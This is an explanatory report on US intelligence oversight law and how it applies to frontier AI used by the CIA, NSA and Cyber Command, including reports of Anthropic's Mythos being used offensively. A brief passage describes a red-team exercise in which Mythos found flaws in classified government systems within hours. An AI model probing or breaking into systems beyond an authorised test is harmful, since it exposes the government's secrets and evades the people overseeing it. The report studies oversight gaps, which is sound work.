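# What happens to accountability when intelligence agencies deploy frontier AI

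## What does it mean to hold a secret agency to account?

In the United States, intelligence oversight is the system of laws, offices and congressional committees that supervises agencies whose work the public mostly cannot see. Most of the system dates from the 1970s. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) recounts that in 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to organize the overthrow of Iran's elected government, no law required him to tell Congress, and Congress had no committee dedicated to intelligence.

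The same system now has to cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces both use these models, but under partly different laws. Who must sign off on an AI-assisted operation, and which members of Congress oversee it, can therefore depend on which organization runs it.

### Five parts of accountability

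A public agency such as the Food and Drug Administration is fairly directly accountable because it publishes its decisions, companies sue it, and reporters can look up what it did. These checks don't work well for an agency that may not even admit that an operation took place, so US law relies on substitutes. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, identifies two: the president must explicitly authorize certain activities, and the executive branch must notify Congress of a broader set. Chesney also counts the standing rules on what each agency may and may not do as part of the same structure. Accountability needs two more parts, for a total of five: somebody has to apply those rules to a given operation, and something has to happen afterwards if the operation goes wrong or breaks the law.

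1. A named person authorizes the act. For the most sensitive operations that person is the president. For many others it is the Secretary of Defense, the head of an agency or an officer well below them. Whoever signs cannot later deny having known.
2. Lawyers review the act before it happens. They usually work for the agency itself, and the Justice Department takes some of the hard questions.
3. Someone outside the agency learns of it. In practice this means a committee of Congress or, for some kinds of surveillance, a special court that Congress created in 1978.
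4. Someone can investigate. An investigator needs access to files and witnesses, and enough independence from whoever gave the order.
5. Consequences follow. An official loses a job or faces prosecution, Congress cuts off money, or the agency changes the program.

The later parts depend on the earlier ones. A committee that never hears of an operation will not investigate it, and an investigation that nobody acts on changes little. A system can do well on some parts and badly on others. For example, a president might sign off on every operation and lawyers might clear them all, while nobody outside the executive branch knows that any of them happened.

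### The agencies and who runs them

"Intelligence community" is the official name for 18 organizations. Two, including the CIA, are independent agencies, and the rest sit within six government departments. President Truman set up the CIA's predecessor in 1946, and Congress turned it into the CIA in 1947. The CIA recruits human sources abroad, and during the Cold War it became the main agency for covert action, which aims to influence conditions in other countries while hiding the American role. The 1947 act did not expressly authorize this. Officials relied on a clause that let the agency perform "such other functions and duties" as the National Security Council might direct, according to Watford in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*.

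The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other electronic signals. It is a member of the intelligence community and also a part of the Defense Department, as are the agencies that run spy satellites and analyze their pictures. The Secretary of Defense therefore has a large hand in American intelligence. Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, put the department's share of the intelligence budget at about 80 percent. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.)

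Cyber Command is a military command for operations in computer networks. It is not part of the intelligence community, though it works alongside the NSA and shares resources with it.

| Body | Main work | Its head answers to | Main committees in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Human sources, analysis, covert action | The president and the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence |
| NSA | Intercepting signals, protecting government systems | The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence, with Armed Services for its military side |
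| Cyber Command | Military operations in networks | The Secretary of Defense | Armed Services |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinating the 18 organizations | The president | Intelligence |
| Defense Department | The armed forces and several intelligence agencies | The president | Armed Services and Appropriations |

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence community and advises the president but does not command the agencies' operations. The Senate confirmed the current director, Jay Clayton, by 51 votes to 47 on July 28, 2026 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). President Trump has since made him "AI czar" as well, coordinating the government's approach to AI, and in November he became acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a permanent one (Isenstadt and Curi, *Trump's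 top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, 2026). One official thus coordinates both the agencies that use AI in secret and AI policy for the rest of the government.

The NSA and Cyber Command also share a leader, under an arrangement known as the dual hat. The Pentagon set up Cyber Command next to the NSA in 2010 so that the new command could grow by using the agency's staff, infrastructure and expertise. The shared leadership was supposed to be temporary, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, but it has lasted. General Joshua Rudd took both posts on March 20, 2026, according to his official biography, NSA's *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, and still held both when Matishak (2026) reported on the agency that September in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*.

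The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that some critics think leading both the NSA and Cyber Command is too much for one person. Others object to a uniformed officer running the world's largest spy agency or believe that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources. The Record also reports that a review under President Biden found "substantial benefits" in the arrangement. Trump nearly ended it in the last days of his first term. The idea of a split came back before his second term, but senior officials dropped it after concluding that it would take too much time and money. In December 2025 Trump signed a defense policy act that bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the Cyber Command chief's responsibilities, which effectively keeps the dual hat in place, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. Rudd is reorganizing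 the NSA into five centers, one of them for AI, and Matishak found it unclear how this would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

### Committees, inspectors general and classification

Congress supervises this work through two groups of committees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (created in 1976) and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (1977) oversee intelligence activities, including those of agencies inside the Defense Department. The four defense committees, Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber, oversee the military. The two groups overlap by design. Each House defense committee has one member on the House intelligence committee, and each Senate defense committee has one member from each party on the Senate intelligence committee.

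Committees that share a member can still dispute which of them supervises an activity. In 2003 the Senate intelligence committee quietly tried to extend its oversight to certain secret military operations, because special operations units were playing a growing role in counterterrorism. According to Chesney, the House and Senate Armed Services committees fought the proposal and won, alongside the Pentagon, which would have had to report more.

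An inspector general leads a team of auditors and investigators inside an agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The CIA, the NSA and the Defense Department each have one. Inspectors general can investigate even the head of their own agency. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules on sensitive information, and had potentially put troops in danger, by discussing a pending strike in Yemen on the commercial messaging app Signal. But inspectors general can't punish anyone they investigate; they can only report their findings and make recommendations. Only the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary, unless Congress removes the secretary through impeachment.

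Classification affects all five parts. Executive officials classify information when they expect its release to damage national security, and they assign it one of three levels (confidential, secret or top secret) according to how serious the damage would be. To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance and a need for the information in their work. Special access programs restrict access further, sometimes to a list of named people. The executive branch controls this system, so the officials who run an operation often have a say in who may know about it. Members of the intelligence committees do hear secrets, but the rules of their chambers stop them from publishing these on their own initiative, so a member who thinks a program is illegal will usually have to object in private.

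### Title 10 and Title 50

The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject. Title 10 contains most of the law on the armed forces. Title 50, on war and national defense, contains much of the law on intelligence, including the 1947 act that created the CIA. National security lawyers use the two numbers as shorthand. DeVine finds that people who speak of "Title 10" or "Title 50" authorities may mean a chain of command, a source of money, a way of making decisions, a set of committees, or the powers and limits that apply to an operation.

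The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 is the standard example of the confusion between Title 10 and Title 50 operations. Navy SEALs carried it out under Vice Admiral William McRaven of Joint Special Operations Command. Yet Leon Panetta, then the CIA director, told PBS that it was a "title 50" operation and that he had overall command, before adding that McRaven was the real commander. The same SEALs could evidently have flown the same mission as a Title 10 operation, under different reporting rules.

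Specialists mostly reject a strict divide between Title 10, for the military, and Title 50, for intelligence. Wall, a former legal adviser to American special operations forces, calls the titles "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive", mainly because the Secretary of Defense has powers under both. Title 10 gives the Secretary control over the whole department, and Title 50 adds authority over the intelligence agencies inside it. The NSA could hardly function if the titles excluded each other. Wall also cites Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who told senators in 2006 that the military's work under Title 10 and the CIA's under Title 50 might look identical "to the naked eye" even though the orders and legal authority came from different places. Watford, an Army lawyer, likewise considers the idea of a strict divide misleading.

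There is much less agreement about supervision. Wall argues that an operation under military command, ordered by the Secretary of Defense, is a military operation however much it resembles spying, and that the problem is Congress's outdated committees. Wall would have Congress redesign them. Chesney is more worried, because the duties to get presidential approval and to notify Congress depend on distinguishing between intelligence collection, covert action and military activity. As the CIA and the military come to do similar work, a growing number of very sensitive operations may escape both duties. Chesney would extend the requirements for high-level approval and notice to secret military operations outside combat zones.

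Both could be right about the law as it stands. If the powers overlap while the reporting rules stay separate, officials have some room to choose which rules apply by choosing how to label an operation. The think-tank analyst James Lewis raised this problem in 2009, when Cyber Command was still being set up. Its commander would have both military and intelligence authorities, and Lewis asked, in an interview that Wall quotes, "Does he get to pick and choose between them?"

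### Frontier AI and its operators

A frontier model is a very large computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text, code and images, and can handle many tasks that nobody specifically programmed it to do. It can translate an intercepted call, summarize thousands of documents or write software that breaks into a network. An agent is such a model with a goal and some tools, such as a command line or database access. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next, sometimes for hours, and one person can run many agents at once. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. An agent also makes many small choices that a trained person would once have made, too fast for a supervisor to follow each one.

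Cyber Command requested $5 million for a program called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for the year after, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. According to the budget documents, the command needs AI to respond to threats faster than human operators can alone.

Cyber operations were already hard to fit into legal categories before AI agents arrived. A single tool inside a foreign network can collect intelligence, prepare for a military operation or do damage, and Watford notes that the same human operator may switch between these within minutes or seconds. An AI agent could switch without a person deciding when.

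Suppose an AI agent has spent a week copying messages from a foreign propaganda office's network and could also wipe the office's servers. The copying is intelligence collection. If CIA officers then instruct the agent to wipe the servers and hide the American role, the operation looks like covert action, which the president would have to approve in a written finding. If Cyber Command gives the same instruction, the Secretary of Defense may be able to approve it, because under a 2018 law many secret military operations in cyberspace do not count as covert action. If the agent had been working for the NSA before Cyber Command took it over, the same general would still be in charge, because one general leads both organizations.

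Congress has so far written separate AI rules for the Defense Department and the intelligence community, even within a single statute, although the NSA belongs to both. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two provisions in the defense policy act of December 2025. One creates a Defense Department team to assess AI models, and the other calls for AI testing standards in the intelligence community.

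The choice of operator might matter a great deal because it can change who has to sign off and which committee hears about it. It might also matter less in practice than in law, because both operators' lawyers work for the executive branch, classification covers both, and both may well use the same model.

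## What are intelligence agencies doing with frontier AI, and what rules have they been given?

American intelligence officials say they use frontier AI, but they rarely say what for. Most of what the public knows about particular uses comes from anonymous sources in newspapers and one senator's remark at a hearing. President Trump set out the agencies' rules on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its full text is public, but it leaves much of the detail to later documents, one of which is secret.

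### What officials have said on the record

CIA director John Ratcliffe gave the fullest official account of what intelligence agencies are doing with frontier AI in a speech to a technology conference on June 30, 2026. He said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" and could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He also said it was fair to compare the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons".

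Most of the concrete changes in the speech concern buying technology. The CIA used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new system, and then at least nine more to assess its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and by the time of the speech had made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe said the agency was "delegating authority to the lowest possible level", which in context seems to mean authority over purchases. He did not say who may approve an operation that uses AI, beyond the general assurance that "only people can decide which path to follow".

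Ratcliffe also said the CIA had reorganized its cyber work. The agency has promoted its Center for Cyber Intelligence, which he called the "sword," to a mission center. A separate directorate now looks after the CIA's own systems and, unlike its predecessor, has no offensive duties.

The CIA's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, told a workshop that the agency had extended its AI strategy to directly support its core missions, including covert action, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. So the CIA officially intends AI to support covert action, but her remarks don't show that it has already used a frontier model in a covert operation.

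NSA officials have mostly talked about getting access to AI models and using them to analyze data. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The next month its cybersecurity chief said AI would help analysts get through large stores of data, and that tasks now taking days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

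The NSA also helps the government test new models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the agency decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Developers can submit those models for government review before release. The program is voluntary, and the deputy director did not say which companies had joined. The NSA therefore looks for security flaws in new models while also being a keen customer for them, interested in what they can do to other people's networks.

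### The reports about Mythos

Nearly all the reporting on how the NSA uses frontier AI concerns one model, Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it gave only about 40 organizations access, saying the model's ability to attack computer systems made a wider release too dangerous. Two anonymous sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA was one of these organizations, and one said others in the Defense Department were also using the model. This was awkward for the department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over contract terms and was defending that decision in court.

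Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Other organizations were mostly using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, which would be a normal use for an agency that protects government networks.

In June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The engineers guide the NSA's use of the model and customize it for particular applications, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Anthropic did not comment, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

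Semafor took the Financial Times report to mean that the NSA was already using Mythos for hacking. TechSpot thought it unclear whether the NSA had used the model in any live campaign or whether the engineers were helping with one. TechSpot's reading fits the evidence better. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting active operations. One source said the model would be good for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but someone could say that about a tool still in preparation.

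The word "offensive" is also ambiguous. It could cover breaking into a foreign network to copy messages as well as to do damage, and the same model might begin both tasks by finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. The reports don't specify which the NSA had in mind, so we can't tell from them which approvals it needed.

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner spoke on the record, but he was summarizing what Rudd had said, and Rudd did not testify to it. The quotation spread widely about a week after The Economist printed it, often as a story about an AI that had hacked the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware, The Economist's writer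 then corrected that version, explaining that the episode was an authorized test.

An unnamed official gave a milder account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran a joint exercise in which Mythos searched highly secure government systems for weaknesses and found some within hours. This is called red-teaming, where an organization attacks its own systems, or invites someone else to, before an enemy does. The official cautioned that Mythos had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also stresses the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them, and notes that the account rests on a single official.

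In both versions, Mythos worked fast and on very sensitive systems, but they differ on whether it got into them. The NSA declined to comment, so the public has only a senator's second-hand remark and an anonymous correction, which is little information about a model that might expose the government's own secrets.

In mid-June the administration then issued an unrelated order requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, which interrupted access to Mythos 5 in parts of the NSA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The administration later dropped the ban on foreign users.

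By August the NSA was using several versions of Mythos again. The New York Times reported on August 16 that the agency had permission to use them experimentally, both to test American military networks and to look for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These details come from a summary by Antipov (2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* ("The US military thought it had got rid of Anthropic"). Antipov writes in the headline that the NSA is testing Mythos "on" those countries' networks, but describes a search for potential weak points in the article itself. Analysts can do some of that searching on copies of software in a laboratory, without touching a foreign computer. If Mythos probed live networks, the NSA was already running some kind of operation, even if it called the work an experiment. Antipov does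 not name the official who gave permission.

The anonymously sourced reports agree that the NSA uses Mythos, and the official who spoke to the Associated Press confirmed that intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic. Two newspapers separately reported that the NSA wants the model for use against foreign targets, so the evidence for that is also fairly good. The evidence that Mythos has been used in a live operation abroad is much weaker.

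### The rules from October 2024

The Biden administration wrote the first detailed rules for intelligence agencies' use of frontier AI. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, it applied mainly to the government rather than private companies. The White House also published a framework with the memorandum that set out what agencies could do with AI and what they had to do before using it.

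The framework sorted uses of AI by risk. It prohibited some, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or taking humans out of decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. It allowed others, which it called "high-impact", only if the agency first followed minimum practices, including assessing the risks, testing the system and training the people who would oversee it.

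Two further requirements made it possible to check whether agencies complied. Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year. If an agency could not follow one of the minimum practices, its chief AI officer could waive the requirement, but only in writing and for a limited time. An inspector general examining the CIA's use of AI could therefore ask for the list and the waivers. Outsiders would have seen little of either, because the agencies' most sensitive uses were secret. The White House could also change these rules without asking Congress.

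### NSPM-11, clause by clause

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which includes the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. The CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command therefore have the same basic AI policy, even though different laws govern their operations. The policy has four pillars.

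**Adoption.** Agencies must identify missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

Under the rules, agencies should adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may customize a model or build their own if security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and they must share the result across the national security enterprise where possible. They must also set up joint exchanges of AI models and data. A model the NSA customized for spying could therefore reach Cyber Command, which has different missions and answers to different committees.

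**Assurance.** The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. No company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that American personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". Having a person watch an AI agent and step in when something goes wrong could meet that definition, even if the person approved none of the agent's steps. Insurance Journal (2026) also observed that the memorandum does not directly settle how much human involvement AI use requires.

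Agencies may not develop or use AI for censorship, for surveillance that is unlawful or unauthorized, or in ways that build in ideological bias. Commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level of command.

This last pillar matters most for oversight because it puts responsibility on people. An agency head can't blame the model or its maker when a program breaks the rules. But the pillar names whole classes of officials and leaves open who must approve a given use, what they must know about the model beforehand, and what record they must keep. A CIA director could be responsible under this pillar for thousands of AI agents without having heard of most of them.

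The ban on unlawful surveillance is similarly limited. It forbids only what the law already forbids, and the executive branch is the first to interpret that law. If government lawyers concluded that an agency may buy Americans' location records from a data broker and have a model search them for patterns, the ban would not stop the agency. NSM-25's prohibitions also depended on executive branch lawyers, but some of the prohibitions described particular acts, which leaves less room for argument.

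Unlike waivers under NSM-25, which released agencies from safeguards, waivers under NSPM-11 let agencies keep suppliers they would otherwise have to drop. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Much of the practical detail is still to come. The memorandum ordered several follow-up documents, with deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

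| Document | Due in 2026 | Who prepares it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | September 3 | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | Not specified |
| Classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" | September 3 | Not specified | No |
| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | September 3 | Secretary of Defense | Not specified |
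| Strategy for managing AI risks | October 3 | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense and NSA director | Yes, after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3 | Secretary of Defense (through the NSA director) and Director of National Intelligence | Where appropriate |

The governance policy for national security systems, the government computer systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence work, is the closest successor to the Biden framework. It must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and should resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules, which the budget office issued in 2025, have their own high-impact AI category and require minimum practices and inventories. The new policy could therefore restore much of what NSPM-11 removed, or exempt intelligence agencies from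 most of it.

The deadline has passed, but neither the policy nor the annex appears to be public. The White House may have circulated a version of the policy inside the government, and it could have finished the annex on time without announcing it. Agencies do have some public guidance on a narrower problem. In March 2026, ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, issued a notice on handling classified information with AI tools (ISOO, 2026).

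The NSA helps shape several of these rules. Its director serves as the "National Manager" for national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out that role and the structure of the committee that must help write the governance policy. NSPM-11 also gives the director a part in the risk strategy and the testing methods. This makes some sense because few other parts of the government understand secure systems as well, but it means the agency is helping to set standards for tools it badly wants to use.

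NSPM-11 does not mention Congress or inspectors general. Their powers come from statute, so an inspector general can still investigate an AI program and a congressional committee can still ask about one. But the reports and reviews the memorandum specifies go to White House officials. Under its final clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a person who believes an agency used AI to spy on them would have to sue under some other law.

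### Safeguards removed, or mostly continuity?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, published the sharpest criticism. In EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) the group argues that NSPM-11 promises to respect rights but tells agencies very little about how to do so, now that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses have gone. EPIC also objects to the wording. The memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", while constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens in the United States too. (The ban on unlawful surveillance has no such limit in the text.)

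The White House's *Fact Sheet* gives nearly the opposite account. It calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It says NSPM-11 makes accountability "a central pillar" of AI adoption and reinforces the existing chain of command.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz take positions between these. Michael Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change. Experts from both parties have long argued that humans must stay responsible for military AI, and both memoranda reflect that view. He worries about whether anyone will believe this White House means it, given how it has treated other limits on its power. A chain of command provides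 accountability only if the people in it respect institutional checks.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a workable model. The government can no longer build the best AI itself, so it has to depend on private companies and find ways to trust what they supply. On Nguyen's reading, NSPM-11 builds that trust by writing safety and control into contracts and expanding the government's own testing, and it requires both speed and safeguards. Nguyen leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as lawful use.

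Part of the disagreement comes from what each reader compares NSPM-11 with. Klare calls the memorandum a more cautious turn, but compares it with Trump's 2025 orders, which aimed to remove regulation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with NSM-25 and describes a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. Horowitz looks mainly at principles, which survived, while EPIC looks at procedures, where the critics have the stronger argument for now. Both administrations accept the principle that "commanders remain responsible", but a written list of high-impact uses and a signed waiver for each exception are much more useful to an investigator. Unless the governance policy restores something like these records, an inspector general will have to find out what AI an agency uses before asking whether the agency used it properly.

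Nguyen recommends that Congress put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the rules on autonomous weapons and the accountability mechanisms into the coming defense and intelligence acts, and fund independent testing. Otherwise a future president can withdraw NSPM-11 with a signature, as Trump withdrew NSM-25.

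## What must Congress be told, and does it depend on who acts?

NSPM-11 does not cover reporting to Congress, so older statutes determine what lawmakers are told about a secret AI operation. For a covert action, the president must sign a written finding and normally report it to the intelligence committees before the operation starts. Ordinary spying needs no finding, but the agencies must still keep the same committees informed. The president or the Secretary of Defense approves secret military operations in computer networks, and the Defense Department tells the defense committees, usually afterwards.

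The answer therefore depends partly on who acts, but also on what the operation is for and how officials classify it. Suppose AI agents break into a foreign ministry's network in a country the United States is not fighting. They copy the ministry's mail for some weeks, then alter its records of a pending arms purchase so that the purchase stalls. The United States hides its role. The CIA, the NSA or Cyber Command could run these agents with the same model and tools, yet have to tell Congress quite different things.

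### Covert action

The main statute is section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Even a completely secret operation falls outside this definition if it influences nothing, as when a spy photographs a document and leaves. The definition covers every part of the government, so the NSA or the Army can carry out a covert action, not just the CIA.

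The statute then lists four exceptions:

1. Activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, traditional measures to keep government programs secure, and administrative work.
2. Traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them.
3. Traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it.
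4. Routine support for the open activities of other American agencies abroad.

Copying the ministry's mail fits the first exception, whoever does it, but altering the purchase records does not, because the purpose is to stop a purchase. Chesney applied this distinction to hacking in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020). Officials can keep access to a foreign network under the intelligence exception even if they foresee using it to cause some effect later. Once they decide to seek that effect, the covert-action rules apply unless another exception does. Chesney assumes that a person makes this decision.

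If no exception applies, the president must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security, and a written finding must record this determination. If the country has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare a finding, somebody must make a written record when the president decides and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. The president must still decide before the action begins. A finding cannot authorize a covert action, or any part of one, that has already happened, and it cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute. A separate provision, section 3094, bars every agency from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists.

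The finding must name each agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the president expects outside parties, such as a foreign government or a private donor, to take a significant part. Government contractors don't count as outside parties, so if an AI company supplied the model under contract and its engineers helped to run it, the finding would not have to mention the company. The statute also doesn't require the president to describe how much freedom the AI agents have. The intelligence committees can ask about both, and agencies must provide the information and the legal basis for the action on request, subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

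### Who hears about a finding, and when

The president must report a finding to the intelligence committees in writing as soon as possible after approving it, and before the action begins. The committees can't veto the action, but they can object in private or try to cut off funding. An administration that expects hard questions may also drop a bad idea on its own.

The president can limit a finding to the Gang of Eight in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". This group consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees and the party leaders of both chambers. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all committee members or give the Gang of Eight a new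 statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the statute sets no limit on renewals. AI agents might finish a whole campaign before the first 180 days end.

DeVine collected the arguments about this arrangement in 2018. Representative Jane Harman complained in a 2006 letter that members who receive such briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Supporters answer that the restriction protects especially sensitive ongoing operations, and that the eight members can still go to the president or use the budget to stop a program. DeVine also found no statute that governs whether committee leaders may share what they hear with their colleagues, so some of the limits Harman described came from custom. Those limits would seriously hinder oversight of AI agents, since few members could judge a technical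 briefing without help.

Sometimes the president tells neither the full committees nor the Gang of Eight beforehand. The president must then "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute does not give a number of days. (The Congressional Research Service's summaries attach this duty to Gang of Eight notices, but in the statute it applies when the president has used neither form of advance notice.)

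Presidents can keep a finding in force while the operation under it grows, so the statute also requires written notice of any "significant change" in an approved covert action and any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. The same rules on timing and audience apply as for a new finding. To judge whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider whether it

- carries a significant risk of loss of life;
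- needs an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
- costs significant money or other resources;
- requires notice under the intelligence funding rules;
- could significantly risk exposing sources or methods; or
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaked.

Suppose the president has signed a finding to obstruct the arms purchase, and CIA officers have been altering the records by hand. If the agency now wants AI agents to disable the ministry's servers, the diplomatic risk alone probably makes that a significant undertaking. Whether the agency must report replacing the officers with AI agents is less clear, because none of the six factors concerns how closely people supervise an operation. A cautious lawyer could treat the change as an expansion of authorities, but a less cautious one could call it a new tool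 for the same job.

The statute also forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The ban depends on intent, so if CIA agents planted a false story in the foreign ministry's files and American newspapers later printed it, the CIA would have broken the ban only if it had meant to influence Americans. The president must also prepare a written plan for responding if a type of covert activity becomes public without authorization.

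### Spying that needs no finding

Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, covers the agents' first weeks in the ministry's network if the CIA or the NSA runs them. The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of all their intelligence activities, including significant planned activities and significant failures. Reports on either must be in writing, give the relevant facts and explain why the activity or failure matters. The president doesn't have to approve the activity, and section 3092 doesn't require anyone else to.

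In practice, much depends on the word "significant". According to DeVine, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence leaves each agency to determine which of its activities it should report. The agency should then generally notify the committees within 14 days of its final determination that it should report the matter. The 14 days therefore start when the agency decides, which could be some time after the agents enter the network.

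Under the directive, agencies should report activities that carry a significant and foreseeable risk of exposure and loss of life, or that they expect to have a major effect on foreign policy. They should also report new collection techniques that mark a "significant departure from previous operations". The first use of AI agents that choose their own route through a foreign ministry's network would seem to qualify. But an agency that has used such agents for a year could reasonably regard their use against another ministry as routine, and the committees would then learn of it only through general briefings or by asking.

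Agencies sometimes brief only the leaders of the two intelligence committees on an especially sensitive collection program. This group, the Gang of Four, has no basis in statute or committee rules, though committee leaders have generally accepted the practice. DeVine's 2018 account describes the briefings as oral, with no notes or written record. The president must give written reasons for restricting access to a covert action finding and revisit the restriction after 180 days, but neither requirement applies to these briefings. A collection program can therefore leave less of a record in Congress than a covert action does.

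### Traditional military activities

The exception for "traditional military activities" takes secret military operations out of the definition of covert action. Congress has never given the phrase a general definition, and its usual meaning comes from a 1991 compromise. A year earlier, the Senate intelligence committee had wanted covert action to include military operations that the United States would never acknowledge. The Pentagon objected that this would cover deception operations and some peacetime psychological operations, and President George H.W. Bush vetoed the bill, as Watford recounts.

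Under the compromise, the exception applies to activities by military personnel under a military commander. The activities must relate to hostilities that are under way or anticipated by the United States. Hostilities count as anticipated when top civilian leaders have approved the activity or the planning for hostilities. The American role in the overall operation must be apparent, or the government must plan to acknowledge it, according to the conference report that DeVine quotes. The government could therefore deny a particular raid or deception, but only if it was part of a larger operation that the government would acknowledge.

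An intrusion into a ministry in peacetime fits this poorly, because there may be no hostilities and no larger operation to acknowledge. Chesney describes years of dispute inside the government over whether such operations needed a finding. Congress tried to settle the matter in 2011, but its wording proved too vague, and it tried again in 2018. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on the question and had limited the military to operations it could conduct openly.

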